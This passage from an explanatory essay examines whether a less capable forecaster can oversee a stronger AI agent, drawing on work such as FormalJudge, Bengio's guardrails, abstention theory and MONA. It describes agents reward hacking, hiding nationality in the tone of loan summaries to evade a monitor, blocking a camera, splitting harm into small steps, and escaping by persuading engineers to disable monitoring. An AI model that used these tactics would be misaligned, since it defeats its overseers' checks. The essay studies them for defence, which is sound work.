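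With the same strong judge, FormalJudge did less well on two other benchmarks, which covered unsafe actions and users' requirements, with 64 to 84 per cent accuracy. The correct verdicts in these tests came from a majority vote of three leading models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, and a deception that fooled all three would count as honest behaviour. Zhou and colleagues trace most remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misses a requirement or misreads the record, so that the solver applies valid logic to the wrong facts.

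FormalJudge also doesn't forecast. It checks a finished record, which already contains the arrival date, and its solver can't predict whether a change that hasn't run yet will delete any records. Still, the experiment suggests that a small model can oversee a much larger one if it only has to answer simple factual questions whose answers it can look up. For a forecast, these questions would help with facts that are already available, such as which tables a command touches.

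An agent can also learn from detailed checks how to pass them. When Zhou and colleagues told agents which formal rules they had broken and let them try again, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent in three rounds. This feedback is useful if the rules capture what people want, but it would also show a dishonest agent exactly what it has to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could meet the formal specifications while pursuing hidden objectives.

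### Harms that are not on the list

A forecaster that checks only for listed harms will approve actions that cause other harms. Suppose the shop's list covers deleted data, double charging and outages. To save the cost of keeping old customer records secure, the agent proposes to encrypt them and discard the key after thirty days. The plan deletes no data, charges nobody twice and causes no outage, but after thirty days nobody can read the records. The forecaster may answer every question on the list correctly and still approve the change.

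*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, and compares the problem to writing laws without loopholes. Bengio and colleagues go further in the 2026 paper, writing that a definition of harm that could withstand an optimising AI would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they say their argument doesn't need a perfect definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and doesn't give the forecaster a goal to pursue. That is a good reason to think a poor definition won't make the forecaster dangerous, but it doesn't help the shop, which relies on the guardrail to stop the agent.

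A better reply is to consider several interpretations of each harm. A forecaster that also counts data nobody can read as deleted would catch the encryption scheme, but more interpretations also produce more false alarms. If there are ten, and each wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless changes independently of the others, the forecaster will block about 18 per cent of harmless changes. The shop could instead add a general question, such as "Will this do anything the owners would object to?", but answering it takes much of the broad understanding that narrow questions were meant to make unnecessary.

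How much an incomplete list matters depends on the agent. If the agent's harmful proposals are accidents, a list based on past incidents will catch many of them. But an agent that benefits from causing harm and knows the list can choose a harm that isn't on it.

### Harm in small steps

An agent can also reach a listed harm through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the guardrail blocks any step that raises the log-odds of losing customer data by 0.1 or more. If the agent takes fifty steps that each raise the log-odds by 0.09, the guardrail allows all of them. Together they raise the log-odds by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90. If the chance of losing the data was 0.1 per cent at the start, it rises to about 8 per cent.

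Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem. Even with the ideal forecaster in charge, they must separately assume that the whole series of approved outputs stays within the overall risk limit. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the steps. A total budget of 0.5 would keep the chance of losing the data below 0.17 per cent, but each of the fifty steps could add only 0.01 on average. A forecaster would have to be very precise to measure such small increases, and an agent that runs for months might use up the budget on useful work.

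Other plans carry almost no risk until the last step. The agent first moves old customer records into a temporary table, which deletes nothing. A week later it proposes to empty all temporary tables, which is normally harmless. A forecaster that has a record of the agent's earlier steps can block this second step without having foreseen the plan. One that is given only the last seven steps, as in *SafePred*, may miss the connection. If the shop's own software empties the temporary tables every Sunday, there is no second proposal to block, so the forecaster must take that routine into account when it judges the first step.

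### Short questions that need broad foresight

A question can be short and precise and still depend on a large part of the world. These four all have a yes-or-no answer:

| Question | What the forecaster has to predict |
|---|---|
| Will this command delete rows from the customer table? | What the command does |
| Will this change cause the loss of customer data within a year? | How other programs and staff will use the data |
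| Will this message persuade an engineer to switch off monitoring? | How a particular person will react |
| Will anyone lose control of this system? | What the agent, other people and other systems will do later |

A forecaster of modest ability might answer the first question almost perfectly. The last question may take more foresight than estimating next month's sales, and its answer depends partly on the agent's own plans. Escape from human oversight, one of the harms that Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to prevent, raises this kind of question. They define escape as actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, such as copying its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to an outside server or persuading operators to disable monitoring.

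The shop could replace the broad question with narrow ones, such as whether an action copies the weights or gives the agent a new password. The forecaster could answer these more reliably, but the list would again be incomplete. For example, an agent might keep its current passwords and persuade an engineer to act on its behalf.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier provides a proof that the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The world model only has to be good enough for the property being proved, and it can allow for many possibilities where the details are unknown.

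For example, the shop could give its agent a database account that has no permission to delete or alter customer records. To prove that no series of commands from this account can destroy the records, the verifier needs a correct model of the database's permissions. The verifier doesn't have to predict which commands the agent will send, so the proof holds however capable the agent is. The agent could find the proof and leave the verifier to check it. The proof would also rule out harm done in small steps, because it covers every series of commands.

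The proof, however, covers only what the model includes. It doesn't rule out harm through an undiscovered flaw in the database software, or through an administrator who deletes the records at the agent's suggestion. A more capable agent is more likely to find a way to cause harm that the model leaves out, so its ability still matters there. The shop can extend the model to include the database software, which is difficult to model but follows clear rules. To prove that nobody will lose control of the system, the shop would also have to model how people respond to persuasion, and no one can yet describe that precisely enough for a proof.

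## Letting the forecaster say it does not know

A forecaster can decline to forecast an action's consequences, which researchers call abstention. The shop can then leave its payment software as it is. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 can abstain by returning a "no prediction" symbol, which can trigger a safe fallback.

The forecaster might not need to be as capable as the agent if it can say when it does not know. An agent that foresees more than the forecaster can use that foresight to cause harm only if the forecaster approves the action. If the forecaster is unsure wherever it would be wrong, and the shop blocks whatever the forecaster is unsure about, the agent can't use its better foresight to get a harmful change through.

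### Flagged and confident errors

Suppose the forecaster's best guess is that a change is harmless, but the change will charge some customers twice. The error is *flagged* if the forecaster also reports that its guess is unreliable, and the shop then blocks the change. If the forecaster instead reports that its guess is reliable, the error is *confident* and the change runs. The agent can exploit only confident errors. However, the shop will also block many good changes, because the forecaster will be unsure about those too.

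In the tenth-century household, flagging would help a great deal. Someone who can't predict what an air conditioner does can still easily tell that they have never seen anything like it. If they refuse every machine they can't explain, they are safe from the one that poisons the household without having to learn any chemistry, but they also have to do without the air conditioner.

The missing duplicate-payment check is a harder case. The forecaster receives only the lines that differ, and they look like hundreds of retry rules it has seen, so nothing in its input gives it a reason to abstain. A forecaster that can abstain doesn't need all of the agent's knowledge, but it must detect when it has too little to make a forecast, and that can also require ability or access it lacks.

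### How strict to be

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful and the rest useful. For each change, the forecaster gives an upper estimate of the chance of harm. The estimate is high if the forecaster expects harm or is unsure.

| Upper estimate of harm | Changes | Of which harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 700 | 1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 200 | 2 |
| 1% to 10% | 80 | 3 |
| Above 10% | 20 | 4 |

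The shop could block every change with an estimate above 1 per cent, or every change above 0.1 per cent:

| Limit | Harmful changes passed | Useful changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 291 |

The stricter limit stops two more harmful changes but blocks 198 more useful ones, or 99 for each harmful change it stops. If a useful change earns £5,000 and a harmful one costs £200,000, as with the retry rule, the shop gives up £495,000 to avoid each £200,000 loss. It would be well worth it if each harmful change leaked the customer database at a cost of £10 million.

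Both limits pass the harmful change in the top row because the forecaster is confident but wrong about it. The figures also assume that the agent's proposals stay the same. If the agent works out why the forecaster approved that change, it can propose a hundred more like it, and both limits will pass them.

### When several models disagree

A simple way to detect uncertainty is to train several models and see whether they agree. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, did this in a method for training an agent from a fixed set of recorded experience. Four neural networks learned from the same records to predict how a simulated robot would move. They started from different random settings and saw the data in a different order. For each state s and action a, the method computes the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

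disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the networks' predictions of an action's result differ by more than a threshold, the simulation sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can't leave and which carries a large penalty. The agent trains entirely inside this simulation and learns to avoid such actions.

Without this safeguard, the agent's real performance on three of the four robots could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests it was exploiting the model's errors. With the safeguard, the agent improved steadily, and its score in the simulation never rose much above its score in the real environment. By contrast, the controller trained in the Doom simulator scored about ten times as high there as in the real game.

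Kidambi and colleagues also prove a bound. Suppose that, wherever the model counts as reliable, its probability for any event is within α of the true one. If the model also has the right starting conditions, the agent's value in the simulation exceeds its real value by at most

2γαR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100R. If α is 0.001, the simulation can overrate the agent by up to 20R. If α is 0.005, the limit is 99R and the guarantee is nearly worthless, so the model has to be very accurate wherever it claims to be reliable.

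The proof assumes that someone can guarantee this accuracy. The experiments used agreement between the networks instead, and networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the shop trains four forecasters. They put the chance of harm from a change to currency rounding at 0.1, 1, 4 and 30 per cent, and the shop blocks the change. For the change that relies on the missing duplicate check, all four receive the same harmless-looking lines and forecast 0.5 per cent. Adding more forecasters with the same access would not help.

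### The most alarming theory that is still plausible

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member's correct prediction of harm, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it adopts the highest harm forecast of any member.

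Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the forecaster has to decide which to take seriously. It ranks them by their probability given the evidence. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory itself and everything ranked above it. Then it uses the highest chance of harm under any theory it has kept. The shop's forecaster might consider three theories about the charges that timed out:

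| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm from the retry rule |
|---|---|---|
| The bank approved almost none of them | 90% | 0.1% |
| The bank approved a few of them | 9% | 5% |
| The bank approved most of them | 1% | 60% |

The chance of harm, averaged over the theories, is about 1.1 per cent. With α = 0.05, the forecaster keeps the first two theories and reports 5 per cent. With α = 0.004, it keeps all three and reports 60 per cent.

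Suppose α is less than δ times the probability that the forecaster gave the true theory before seeing any evidence. Then, by the theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the reported figure is never below the true chance of harm. If that initial probability was 10 per cent and the shop wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

This approach lets the forecaster be less capable than the AI it judges in one important respect. The forecaster doesn't have to know which theory is true, or even think the true one likely, as long as it considers that theory. If all three of its theories assume that the duplicate-payment check is still running when it isn't, the guarantee no longer applies. A less capable forecaster will probably think of fewer theories, so ability still matters for imagining what could go wrong.

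Considering more theories makes the forecaster more cautious. If it starts with a million equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00000005 to give the same confidence. The forecaster will then keep almost every theory that the evidence hasn't practically ruled out. Some of those theories will predict disaster from harmless changes.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game where the player repeatedly chooses among ten options. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, sets the average reward of each option. To imitate a conflict between profit and safety, a very high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. With α near 0, the forecaster rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the player earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did only about as well as a forecaster that averaged over the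 rules, even though the test was favourable, with the true rule always among those considered.

Caution may be especially useful when an agent can tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory defines harm as customers paying twice, and another as complaints about double payment appearing in the log. While the log works, no data can distinguish them. A forecaster with a small enough α keeps both theories and can block the agent's first attempt to suppress the log, if the first theory also counts tampering as harm. The paper lists several open problems, including how to limit the overcaution and how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the neural network that would have to estimate these probabilities in practice.

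### Answering only when every explanation agrees

A forecaster can also refuse to answer until it is certain. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learning problem in which an adversary picks each case. The learner must either predict the outcome accurately or answer "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. A single wrong prediction counts as failure, and the learner may refuse only a limited number of times.

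Their general method starts with a list of possible explanations. If all of them predict the same outcome, the learner gives that prediction. If they disagree, it refuses to predict, observes the outcome and crosses off every explanation that was wrong. Each refusal removes at least one explanation, so a list of N explanations allows at most N − 1 refusals.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a troublemaker starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who the two are. With 20 regulars there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to refuse to predict at most 379 times, although the regulars can form more than a million groups.

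This guarantee holds however capable the adversary is. An agent could know who the troublemaker is, choose every group to confuse the owner, and still not cause one wrong prediction. That is good evidence that a weaker forecaster can be safe in principle. But the guarantee requires the true explanation to be on the list and the forecaster to find out the answer after it refuses to predict. The shop can run a retry rule on a copy of the payment system to see whether it charges twice, but it has no safe way to find out whether a message would persuade a real engineer to switch off monitoring.

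Requiring certainty can also greatly increase the number of cases a forecaster must see. Suppose harm occurs under exactly one combination of 20 yes-or-no settings. A forecaster that predicts "no harm" until it has seen the harm makes only one mistake. A forecaster that must be certain may first have to see 2²⁰ − 1 combinations, which is more than a million. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case of this kind and calls the demand for absolute certainty excessive. Whether it is excessive for the shop depends on how much harm the one mistake would do.

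### Asking for help before a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that chooses its own actions but can ask a mentor what to do. The mentor could be one of the shop's engineers. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The system never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

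It can use an answer again because the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the assumption is

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.

Even so, if the system asks the mentor about a share of situations that shrinks towards zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, although the mentor always knows how to avoid it. The proof divides the situations into so many groups that the system never gets an answer about most of them. An answer about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the system has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but taking a 1 in 100,000 risk 500,000 times leaves less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

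The outlook is better if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The system then follows its best guess at the rule, but asks if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. Learning keeps wrong guesses rare, and asking keeps each wrong guess from being very dangerous. Over T rounds, the risk in excess of the mentor's shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million rounds, this gives:

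| Features | Questions to the mentor | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 370,000 | 14% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not what a real system would need. They suggest this guarantee is of little use for payment software unless someone can describe each change with very few features. The system is only about as safe as its mentor. An engineer who doesn't know that the storage provider erases all backups along with the main copy will give dangerous advice.

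### When an adversary chooses the cases

An agent that searches for the forecaster's errors will propose actions unlike those in the training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) examines what a yes-or-no classifier can guarantee against an adversary who knows its training data, settings and how it works.

The algorithm first trains the classifier, and the adversary then chooses a batch of test cases. Without seeing the correct answers, the algorithm looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training cases but often disagrees with it on the test batch. It refuses to classify the cases on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

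With n training cases and n test cases, the algorithm misjudges at most about √(d/n) of the test cases and refuses to judge at most a similar share of cases like those in training. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of the possible rules by the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. If d is 10 and n is 100,000, the limit is about 1 per cent, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with about 0.01 per cent without an adversary.

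As with the bar, the guarantee holds however capable the adversary is, but the correct rule must be among those the classifier can learn. The algorithm must also see the test cases as a batch, because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, and only the cluster is suspicious. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved such a guarantee is impossible without these test cases. A shop that approves each change as it arrives has no batch to examine, although it could hold all changes until the evening.

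The guarantee limits the share of errors but doesn't prevent any particular one. One per cent of 100,000 verdicts is 1,000 errors, and a single one could let the agent delete the customer database. The guarantee also limits refusals only for cases like those in training. If the agent's proposals are completely different from past changes, the forecaster may refuse all of them.

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, do without the batch. Cases arrive one at a time, and an adversary may insert any number of its own among the normal ones. The learner can refuse the inserted cases at no cost, so its error is the number of wrong verdicts plus the number of normal cases it refuses. If the learner knows how normal cases are distributed, its error grows as

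d² log T

over T cases. With d = 10 and a million cases, that is about 1,400, leaving out a constant factor, however many cases the adversary inserts. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, Goel and colleagues have results only for certain simple classes of rules. For rules with d = 1, the error grows as √(T log T), or about 3,700 for a million cases. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) takes up the problem of an unknown distribution.

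Their algorithm sometimes gives a verdict even though it is unsure, because a mistake there would eliminate many possible rules. This is an efficient way to learn if mistakes do little harm, but the shop's forecaster would be learning from mistakes that caused double charges and lost data.

### Programs whose effects no algorithm can decide

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no forecaster can do this job. They argue that strict containment would require simulating a program that may include every program a universal computer can run, which is impossible in both theory and practice.

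The difficulty comes from the halting problem. Take any harmless program and add a final line that deletes the customer database. The new program does harm if the original eventually stops, and does none if the original runs forever. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it does harm could therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a forecaster that correctly answers yes or no for every program, but a forecaster that can decline to answer could still be right whenever it does answer. For example, it could approve only programs it can prove harmless within ten minutes. It would not have to recognise the undecidable cases, because it would refuse them along with everything else it had failed to prove harmless.

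Such a forecaster will always refuse some harmless programs, and undecidability theory can't be used to work out how many of them the shop would have wanted. The agent can reduce the number by writing code that is easy to check. Undecidability is also no reason to require a forecaster as capable as the agent, because the limit applies to every algorithm, including forecasters far more capable than the agent.

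### How well language models know their limits

Many forecasters are language models, which have to learn from training when to be unsure because they don't keep a complete list of explanations and rule them out. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a method for training models to answer "I don't know" when they lack the knowledge they need. One of its measures is precision, the share of these "I don't know" answers that were justified. Precision was 92.1 per cent on HaluEval, a set of questions about invented answers, and 78.3 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions.

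The researchers then put relevant facts into the prompt. The model's overall results improved on both sets, but precision fell to 68.6 per cent on HaluEval and rose to 81.4 per cent on SciQ. The researchers suggest that, because of how they trained the model, it may not fully understand instructions about the facts it receives. If the shop's forecaster behaved as the model did on HaluEval, about three in ten of its refusals would be unnecessary even when it had the relevant information.

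The shop loses useful changes to unnecessary refusals, but confident errors are the ones an agent can exploit. Some of the evidence on these errors is worrying. In the study of medical trials, the true results fell outside the models' ranges far too often, even though nobody had chosen the trials to mislead the models. Training an agent on the forecaster's verdicts would push it to find cases where the forecaster is confident and wrong. The shop could test for this by having a capable agent search for harmful changes on a copy of its systems, then counting how many the forecaster confidently approves.

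## Designing rewards so that forecast errors do not pay

Training steers an agent towards a forecaster's errors because those errors earn reward. If the shop changes what earns reward, the agent may have no reason to look for these errors, even though the forecaster still misses many harmful changes.

### Credit only for foreseen benefits

Christiano proposed building *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Here the overseer is the forecaster. Suppose the shop's agent finds a trick that would raise recovered sales in a way the forecaster can't foresee. An agent rewarded for the sales figure would learn to use the trick, but an approval-directed agent would gain nothing from it.

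This limits the agent to plans that the forecaster can recognize as good, but Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will work carelessly, and somebody will soon notice. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the problem.

The ratings must reflect how bad a harm would be. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 to crossing when the bridge will collapse, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

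Approval doesn't remove the overseer's blind spots. A critic of the proposal objected that the agent's search would find a series of actions whose description brainwashes the overseer into approving them. The reply was that the overseer should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and that even a stupid process will find actions the overseer misjudges if it searches for long enough. The forecaster therefore again needs to be as capable as the AI it judges, unless it can avoid rewarding what it doesn't understand.

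### Wei Dai's question

Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, asked Christiano why the overseer can't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but developers could raise that level later. The agent could also explain each action it proposes.

Christiano doubted that the rule had a clear meaning, because every action has many consequences that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, the retry rule sends extra traffic to the bank and changes what the shop's support staff see. Nobody traces all such effects, so a forecaster that rejected every action with unknown consequences would reject everything.

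He also pointed out that the rule forbids actions that work for reasons nobody knows, and intelligent behaviour probably depends on such actions. Strengthening the overseer might not help for long, because a stronger agent would by then have found more sophisticated actions that the overseer still couldn't explain. Explanations help only in part, because the agent may have learned things from complicated patterns in its training data that a short explanation can't convey.

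Dai replied that the overseer could see from the record that such actions turn out well. Suppose the shop's records show hardly any reports of double charging when the software waits 90 seconds before resending a charge. The delay may give the bank time to reject duplicates, or the program that reports duplicates may miss the late ones because it compares only charges made within a minute of each other. The records look the same in both cases, so a forecaster that favors the delay because it worked before will reward it in both, and an agent that knows about the one-minute limit can exploit this. Christiano said that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" brings back the original problem, in which the agent may know something the overseer doesn't.

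Dai then asked whether an overseer who made the decisions personally would make the same mistakes. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work, unless they are lucky or use a very powerful search. Dai objected that someone who tries many ways of protecting a network may find one that merely stops the detector from noticing attacks, mistake the lack of alerts for success, and keep using similar methods. Dai is right that reasoning from a misleading record is risky for anyone, but a training procedure that makes a million attempts will produce such a record far more often than an engineer who makes ten.

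The two of them were partly discussing different losses. A strict forecaster costs the shop useful actions, and a generous one lets harmful actions earn reward:

| The forecaster gives credit for | Useful actions the shop loses | Harmful actions that can earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits whose cause it understands | Those that work for unknown reasons | Those whose harm it overlooks |
| Benefits that similar actions had before | Those unlike anything in the records | Also those with a misleading record |
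| Measured results | Those that pay off too late to measure | Also those that tamper with the measurement |

The first kind of loss can lead to the second. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Anyone who always refuses such proposals gives up a large range of things the AI could do, and will be tempted to relax that rule if a rival accepts them and does better.

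### One step at a time

MONA, the Google DeepMind method, turns approval into a training procedure. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the forecast that stands in for all later ones. The procedure repeats at the next state, but no later reward flows back to the earlier action.

Suppose the shop's agent first writes tests for a new retry rule and then writes the rule itself, which scores by passing the tests. Thin tests are easy to pass:

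| | Score for the tests | Score for the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours thin tests because their total reward is higher. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, 0.6 for thin tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so it favours thorough tests. The forecaster only has to rate thin tests a little lower, for any reason, and doesn't have to recognise them as the start of a trick.

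Farquhar and colleagues call the trick *multi-step reward hacking*, meaning that the agent earns a high reward for a strategy nobody wanted, and at least two of its steps were necessary for that reward but not enough by themselves. An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if controlling it directly could raise the agent's reward. They prove that an action carries control incentives over every later state and reward under ordinary training, but only over the present state, reward and approval under MONA.

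MONA still rewards the agent for the forecaster's approval of its current action, so the agent gains from misleading the forecaster about that action. If the forecaster had scored the thin tests at 0.8, MONA would have taught the agent to write them. It would also teach the agent to switch off the duplicate-payment check in a single change, if the forecaster overlooked the harm and rated that change highly.

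The agent can still outperform its forecaster. Suppose A(s, a) is the value an expert would achieve by taking over after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimised MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because at each step it chooses an action at least as good as the expert's. If the expert follows the best possible strategy, the agent's behaviour is also optimal.

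### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the main experiments. In the first environment, which resembles the shop's example, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then the program. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were correct, but was not instructed to judge how much they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer, followed by a program that always gave that answer. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

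In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were nearly perfect, which should have been impossible without using nationality.

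The agent trained without MONA had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the applicant was Welsh, the agent described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned that the same gap between income and spending needed careful consideration. The MONA agent scored about 70 per cent, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

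In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent with ordinary training still hid this information. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The monitor therefore explains little of the result, and most of the difference comes from whether the reward for the decision is also used to train the summary.

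The third environment is a small grid in which the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, but an agent can score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. Agents that planned only one step ahead under MONA didn't do this, while agents that planned far enough ahead did. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the agent often failed at the task unless it could plan a few steps for itself. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without blocking the camera for at least one planning horizon.

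These experiments show that a forecaster can prevent a trick it doesn't detect, but none of them tested a forecaster weaker than the agent. The agent and its judge used the same model in both language tasks, and in the programming task the researchers handicapped the agent by telling it to be a bad programmer. In a discussion of the results, Farquhar and colleagues said they expected a less capable judge to suffice for the programming task, because it only has to assess whether individual tests are valid and correct. They also said the core team had moved on to other work.

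Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the grid environment. In the released results for one type of neural-network agent, the agent used the trick in 91.5 per cent of games after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never used the trick and achieved the intended result 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect forecaster in that version of MONA with simple statistical classifiers, trained on recorded moves to predict good behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but achieved the intended result only 11.9 per cent of the time.

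This is very weak evidence that an imperfect forecaster is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training could produce either a competent agent or a cheating one.

### Foreseeing the payoff but not the method

Filan (2025) discussed MONA's weak points in a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of its inventors. If the forecaster rates thin and thorough tests equally, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either, and the outcome depends on which the agent happens to try first. Lindner agreed that the judge in the programming experiment probably slightly favored thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was realistic, because people also find it odd when every test is the same. The team had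 not tried a judge without that preference.

A more serious problem arises when the forecaster predicts that an action will work but not how. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a new complaints form that takes half an hour to fill in. Complaints will fall because customers give up, and the forecaster predicts the fall but not the reason for it.

| What the forecaster foresees | Its rating of the form |
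|---|---|
| No effect on complaints | No credit |
| Fewer complaints, because customers give up | Low |
| Fewer complaints, for reasons it doesn't know | High |

A forecaster in the top row is too weak to be fooled. If the shop replaces it with one that has learned from thousands of companies that longer forms go with fewer complaints, the new forecaster may fall in the bottom row, where a better prediction makes the reward less safe. Greater capability helps only if the forecaster also understands why the complaints fall. Lindner accepted that this middle position exists but thought the other two more likely. Filan suggested it would be common when an agent sets up a company or a program to pursue some target, because the forecaster could be confident that the target will be met without being able to tell how.

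Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this in the loan environment. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again. The researchers expect a prediction market to have the same weakness, since traders who notice the hidden signal will predict a high reward without reporting that anything is wrong. They therefore rank consulting a more powerful predictor as less safe than relying on the overseer's own forecast, though it allows the agent to use more strategies. This counts against making the forecaster as capable as the agent as a general remedy, at least where the forecaster reports only a number.

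Filan also raised an objection from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its reader judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the reader pictures a bestseller and doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI, they will approve the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner agreed that such a plan could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a harmful plan usually look strange and would have to look better than ordinary ones. His argument is plausible for an agent that starts out with no such plan, but less reassuring for one that already has its own aims and understands how the forecaster judges.

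Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA is not guaranteed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Each step towards a harmful result may happen to look best. An agent may also reason about its own future and commit itself to a plan that its training never rewarded. MONA also does not address harm done in a single step. In the programming environment, for example, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs.

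They recommend making each step small enough for the forecaster to judge. The shop could require a separate proposal for every file the agent changes, instead of approving a week's work at once. But nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

MONA's other drawback is weaker performance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure than they were that a human overseer would have marked down AlphaGo's 37th move. Lee Sedol and the commentators didn't dismiss the move when they saw it, and some of the program's strange openings make sense after about ten further moves. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgments of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass its judge. This experiment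 would directly test how much a weaker forecaster limits an agent's performance, but Farquhar's team had not run it.

### A small chance of a large penalty

MONA does not address single harmful actions, which need other methods. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a method for a forecaster that can recognise a forbidden action only occasionally. The less likely detection is, the larger the penalty, a principle he takes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's writing on punishment.

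Suppose a forbidden action gains the agent 1, the forecaster catches it with a probability of 1 per cent, and an agent that is caught forfeits the gain and pays a penalty P. The expected reward is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P

which is negative if P is above 99. For a gain g and a detection probability p, the penalty must exceed g(1 − p)/p.

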